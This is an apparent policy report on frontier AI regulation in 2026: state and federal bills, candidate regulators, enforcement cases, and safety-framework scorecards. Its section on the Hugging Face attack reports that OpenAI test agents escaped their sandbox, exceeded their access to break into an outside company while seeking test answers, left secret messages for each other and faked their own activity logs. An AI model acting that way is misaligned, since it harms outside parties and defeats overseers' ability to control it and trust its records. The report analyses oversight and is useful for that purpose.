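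In August, after its own agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53. Developers would have to monitor models during training and testing for conduct that could get past another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. They would also need better protection against models that circumvent internal controls. These changes would fill a gap in the law, but the monitoring rule is narrow. It might not cover the test in which Anthropic's Mythos 5 attacked a software project, because the reported harm did not involve confidential information.

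OpenAI says that harmonising state laws "does not mean freezing safety requirements in place". But its June blueprint would have Congress incorporate the state laws and then override them, so a standard that states adopted as a starting point could become the upper limit. Anthropic also prefers federal rules, but when it endorsed SB 53 it said that AI progress "won't wait for consensus in Washington". Amodei now wants governments to have blocking power, which compatible disclosure laws would not give them.

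Uniform state laws would also give Congress fewer ideas to choose from. The June draft used California's 15-day deadline for incident reports, while the July bill sets a 72-hour deadline, as New York does. If New York had copied California's law completely, Congress would have had no state example of a faster deadline.

### Which agency should be in charge?

A regulator needs the power to make rules, expert staff, steady funding and some protection from political pressure, and none of the candidate agencies has all four.

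| Regulator | Rulemaking power | Staff | Money | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under secretary of commerce for AI security (July FRONTIER Act) | Yes, on frameworks, verifiers and raising thresholds | No provision | Registration fees, for registration costs only | Commerce secretary appoints the head |
| CAISI now | None | Technical testers | Commerce Department budget | No statute of its own |
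| CAISI under the June draft | Broad | Higher pay for experts | $100 million a year for three years, plus licensing fees | Commerce secretary appoints the director |
| FTC | Yes, mainly on unfair or deceptive practices | Mostly lawyers and economists | Annual funding from Congress | Several commissioners, but the president has dismissed some |
| New York's financial regulator | Broad | New office in an experienced agency | Fees from large developers | Part of the governor's administration |
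| California's Office of Emergency Services | No similar power | Emergency managers | State budget | Part of the governor's administration |
| EU AI Office | The European Commission can adopt detailed rules | More than 125 people in 2025 | EU budget | Part of the Commission |

The July FRONTIER Act gives its under secretary a lot of power but contains few provisions establishing the office. One line in the definitions has the commerce secretary appoint the official, whereas the president nominates the department's other under secretaries and the Senate confirms them. The bill sets no term of office and gives no special power to hire experts, yet three sets of regulations would be due within 180 days. If choosing a candidate took 60 days and public comment took another 60, the new official would have 60 days left to recruit staff, write the rules and answer the comments.

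The June draft gave CAISI most of this work and better resources. Bullock notes that it would have moved CAISI out of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which does not regulate companies. But CAISI's authority would have expired after three years, just as the new regulator was gaining experience. DLA Piper notes that the commerce secretary would have appointed CAISI's director. Bullock describes the current secretary, Howard Lutnick, as generally sceptical of AI safety concerns, so neither version would protect the regulator from an unsympathetic superior.

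The FTC is better suited to policing deceptive statements than to running the whole regulatory system. It knows how to investigate false claims but has little experience testing models for dangerous capabilities. It is also less independent than it looks: President Trump dismissed its two Democratic commissioners in 2025, and Broadband Breakfast reports that only two commissioners voted on the July policy statement.

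New York's new office is the strongest of the state regulators. According to Cooley, it can write rules, including on further reporting and publication, and its parent agency already handles reports of cyber incidents. California's emergency office mainly receives reports. Bullock points out that xAI can satisfy SB 53 with a brief, general framework, and that California has no realistic way to demand the detail that xAI's competitors provide. New York could try to demand it, but Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can closely supervise software companies based in California. Illinois has a similar weakness, because its law requires audits but gives no agency explicit power to define what counts as a good audit.

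The European AI Office has a dedicated staff and the Commission's powers behind it, but it is part of the Commission, so political leaders can influence its decisions.

Bullock would put the federal government in charge because it has far more expertise and money than any state. That is true of the government as a whole, but a federal office with no staff or budget would start out weaker than New York's. Congress could fund the office through a levy on large developers, give its head a fixed term with Senate confirmation, and place the office outside the Commerce Department, whose main job is to promote American business. Congress made a similar separation for nuclear power in 1974. It abolished the Atomic Energy Commission, partly because the agency both promoted the industry and regulated its safety, and gave the safety work to a separate commission.

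## What has happened where such duties already apply?

California and the European Union have had such duties in force the longest. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, before the other two state laws that the American Enterprise Institute compares in *Regulating the Frontier*. The EU's duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, though the European Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until a year later. The largest developers now publish more about how they manage risk, but neither California nor the EU has yet shown that it can make them keep their promises.

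### Fuller frameworks, weaker pledges

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published or updated fuller safety frameworks by early June 2026, as American and European deadlines approached. Google DeepMind's framework now covers manipulation, internal deployment and misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend). Meta's describes in more detail the threats it considers. These companies already had voluntary frameworks, so it is hard to isolate what the laws added, but the timing suggests that the deadlines helped prompt the changes.

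Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their frameworks by softening or dropping earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some now make a pause depend on what competitors do. SB 53 allows such changes as long as the company publishes them with a justification.

When Anthropic asked for a transparency law in 2025, it argued that a statute would prevent the leading companies from withdrawing their disclosures. The disclosures remain in place so far, but Anthropic and three of its rivals have withdrawn some of the commitments in them. Legal risk may be part of the reason, since breaking a pledge can now lead to a fine. The new conditions about competitors suggest that commercial pressure mattered at least as much.

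### An early dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Five weeks after SB 53 took effect, OpenAI released a coding model called GPT-5.3-Codex. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. At that level, the framework calls for safeguards against the model deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

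OpenAI replied that the safeguards apply only when a model has both high cyber ability and long-range autonomy, meaning the ability to work alone for long periods. It believed this model lacked that autonomy. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report published with the model. The company has no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relies on substitute measures. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI did not find the wording ambiguous. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

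The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. Because the framework was public, outsiders were able to challenge the release within days. But when a law holds a company to its own words, ambiguity helps the company, because a court would hesitate to fine it for following one reasonable reading of them. Courts often read an ambiguous contract against the party that drafted it, and legislators could apply the same rule to safety frameworks.

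### Did California have a right to know about the Hugging Face attack?

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July was a harder test of SB 53's reporting duty. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how it happened. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out attacks, because it was measuring how well they could hack. The models found an unknown flaw in the one service that linked their closed test environment to the outside. They moved from machine to machine until they reached the internet, then broke into Hugging Face because they reasoned that it might hold the answers to the test. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI realized that it came from OpenAI's own testing.

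At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. His answer is open to doubt. Nobody reported a death, an injury or a catastrophe, so the only part of SB 53 that could apply is its clause on deceiving the developer. That clause exempts tests designed to provoke deception. KQED treats OpenAI's evaluation as exempt, but OpenAI designed it to measure hacking rather than deception.

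The best evidence of deception came out after Snow spoke. In late August, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported that the agents had left secret messages for each other and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking logs looks very much like deceiving the developer. The state would still have to show that the deception demonstrated a materially increased catastrophic risk, but the fact that about 700 agents joined an attack on an outside company is reasonable evidence of that.

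The public learned about the attack because Hugging Face and OpenAI disclosed it. Anthropic and Meta later disclosed breakouts of their own. SB 53 required none of these disclosures. OpenAI let METR and Redwood investigate only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular behaviour in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the company responded.

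Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". Outsiders can check whether a framework is online, but they can't check incident reports or summaries of internal risk because California keeps both secret.

### California sues under older laws

Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, was already building an AI accountability programme in February, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He was then investigating sexual images made with xAI's chatbot, an issue SB 53 does not cover. In August he opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack. That month a group of states also wrote to OpenAI about the attack, in a letter from the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026).

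California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued the company on 16 November. He had also said that his team was "looking very closely" at Anthropic (Cheng, *Rob Bonta*, 2026).

The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs, weeks before the attack, that agents had escaped their test environment. It also alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how closely it watched such tests. According to the state, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites*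 (2026) reports a further allegation that OpenAI never set up the continuous monitoring its own Preparedness Framework called for. No court has ruled on any of these claims.

SB 53 forbids developers from failing to follow their published frameworks, but the first page of the complaint against OpenAI cites California's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. The state could still rely on SB 53 indirectly, because the Unfair Competition Law treats a breach of another law as unfair competition. That law also lets the state seek a court order and OpenAI's improper gains.

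The penalty under the Unfair Competition Law is up to $2,500 per violation for each of the two defendants, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The maximum would be $400,000 if it counted 80 losses of control, and $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 hostile actions against Hugging Face. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, under this law and a related one, by counting a very large number of misleading marketing communications as violations. This old consumer law could therefore cost a developer far more than SB 53, which caps penalties at $1 million per violation.

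The state also accuses OpenAI of obstructing its investigation by withholding details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). A duty to report each loss of control would have given the state much of this information without a subpoena.

### Who signed the EU's Code?

About two dozen companies had signed the whole Code of Practice when the EU's duties began in August 2025. They included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets the AI Act's transparency and copyright rules. Meta refused to sign, and the large Chinese developers had not signed either.

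A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under the Act as one that does, but it loses a ready-made way to show compliance and must persuade the European AI Office that its own methods are good enough. In a letter to Governor Newsom, OpenAI (2025) encouraged California to treat developers that signed the Code, or made a safety agreement with a federal agency, as compliant with state requirements. This would have avoided duplicate work, but California would have depended on EU or federal officials to notice a breach.

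For the first year, the AI Office mostly had to rely on cooperation. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, restrict or withdraw a model, and impose fines. Developers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

### The first European cases

The summer's attacks gave the Commission an early reason to use these powers. By mid-October the AI Office was looking into how OpenAI and Anthropic test and contain their models, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). On 6 December, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies and could open formal investigations that month. *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*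 (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decision may slip into January and describes the investigations as the first formal enforcement cases under the Act.

The Commission could have trouble winning. The AI Act exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers think this exemption covers the attacks. It does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but OpenAI can reply that it never intended to test its models on the real internet. OpenAI has said that the attackers included GPT-5.6 Sol as well as an unreleased model, which may give the Commission a better argument. If Sol was already on sale in Europe, the exemption would not cover OpenAI's handling of it.

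Timing is another difficulty, because the attack on Hugging Face took place in July, weeks before the Commission's power to fine began on 2 August. OpenAI could argue that a fine for July's conduct would be retroactive. The Commission would have a stronger case if it could show that weak monitoring continued after 2 August.

### What do the framework scores measure?

Two groups have scored what companies promise. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, assesses twelve companies' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. It supports each of its 780 scores with reasons and quotations from the framework, so readers can check them.

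Anthropic scored highest at 34% and Cohere, a Canadian developer, lowest at 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the group's best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so much of the shortfall comes from companies not doing what a competitor already does. The largest gap was in governance, where such a company would have scored 75% and the median was 20%.

Most of the twelve companies scored close to zero on looking for risks outside the categories they had listed in advance. All scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was zero, and seven companies scored zero on internal audit. A company can appoint a risk officer or set up an audit team without any new science, so a lack of science does not explain the low scores on these last two measures.

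The criteria build on a model of good practice that SaferAI helped to develop, so a low score partly measures disagreement with SaferAI. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that scoring involves judgement and that low scores may be natural in such a young field. They found that some companies had weakened commitments between versions without clear justification. SB 53's requirement to explain material changes should make that harder, but the study came out just before the law took effect.

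The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index is broader, grading nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The grades are based on public evidence and a survey that five of the companies answered. Seven outside experts graded each area on an absolute scale, and the institute averaged their grades. One of the experts founded Encode, which, like the institute, campaigns for AI regulation. The table shows each company's overall and safety framework grades, and its position on the EU Code when the duties began.

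| Company | Overall grade | Safety framework grade | EU Code, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B- | Signed |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | Signed |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | Signed, as Google |
| Meta | D+ | C- | Refused |
| Z.ai | D- | D- | Not a signatory |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | Not a signatory |
| xAI | F | D | Signed the safety chapter only |
| DeepSeek | F | F | Not a signatory |
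| Mistral | F | F | Signed |

Since the previous edition, in winter 2025, OpenAI has fallen from C+ to C and xAI from D to F, while Meta has risen from D to D+. Signing the Code is a poor predictor of a company's grade, since Mistral signed all of it and came last, while Meta refused to sign and came fourth. Mistral's low grade may partly reflect secrecy, because the Code does not require signatories to publish their full frameworks. The institute also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June, two months before the Commission's new powers began.

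Neither study can show whether a company does what it says in writing. The index ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment, citing its broad range of tests and its work with outside testers. By then, OpenAI had noticed irregular behaviour by its agents, and a few weeks later the agents attacked Hugging Face. A company can run many good tests on its models and still fail to watch them during those tests.

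Scores that reward openness are also hard to interpret when a developer discloses nothing. Anthropic and OpenAI were the first to disclose that their models had broken out of tests. A developer that has disclosed no breakouts may have had none, or may have failed to notice them.

### What has compliance cost?

Companies rarely publish what they spend on compliance, so there is little public evidence on cost. The best-known official estimate dates from 2021, when the European Commission proposed the AI Act. The Commission estimated that compliance would cost an extra €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, such as software for screening job applicants. Lawmakers added the duties for general-purpose models later, so the estimate does not cover what frontier developers would spend to meet them.

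SB 53 probably costs the leading developers little compared with their other spending, because they already tested their models and published frameworks. The extra work is mainly legal review, quarterly summaries and a system for reporting incidents. The cost could be much higher for a company that crosses the revenue threshold without a safety team.

There is also little sign that disclosure duties have delayed models. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. The pause came after its models had escaped and while it was worried about their hacking ability. The most abrupt interruption of the year came from federal export controls rather than a disclosure law, and affected Anthropic's Fable within days of its public release in June.

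Companies have held some AI products back from Europe. In 2024 Meta withheld a model that could handle images as well as text, blaming unpredictable European regulation. That dispute was mainly about data protection and came a year before the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began. It is hard to tell what caused later delays, because companies seldom give detailed reasons for launching late in Europe.

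### Whose predictions have held up?

In 2024, eight members of Congress from California urged Governor Newsom to veto SB 1047 and called the concerns behind it "hypothetical". Senator Wiener now says of the bill's supporters, "It turns out we were right, and the critics were wrong". He is right about loss of control, which the critics had dismissed as science fiction. It is too early to say whether the supporters were also right about mass casualties, and the known breakouts caused far less than the $500 million in damage that would have qualified as critical harm under SB 1047.

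Wiener also told Mission Local that SB 1047 would have covered the attack on Hugging Face. The bill's text supports this claim well. It defined a safety incident to include a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested, if this demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. The bill would also have required outside audits starting in 2026, though nobody can know whether an auditor would have found the flaw in OpenAI's test environment.

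Opponents of state laws predicted heavy burdens. A draft of President Trump's executive order on state AI laws called SB 53 a "burdensome disclosure and reporting law", according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*. In its 2025 letter, OpenAI warned that a new liability regime could push startups out of California. There was little evidence of heavy burdens in the first year. That year did not really test OpenAI's warning, because SB 53 created no new liability for damage and exempts smaller companies from most of its duties.

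Newsom vetoed SB 1047 mainly because smaller models might be just as dangerous. That concern has less support so far. The companies that disclosed breakouts this summer, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, are among the largest developers. This is a reason to put the heaviest duties on the largest developers for now, though smaller companies may have had breakouts they did not notice or disclose.

Supporters of disclosure expected it to give governments the facts they need to write later rules. Published frameworks have done this to some extent, since researchers can compare them and campaigners can challenge them. Incident reporting has not done so, and officials learned about the summer's attacks mostly from the victim, from companies that chose to disclose them and from investigators working within limits set by OpenAI. Even OpenAI, which supported SB 53 only after Newsom had signed it, now wants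 the law strengthened.
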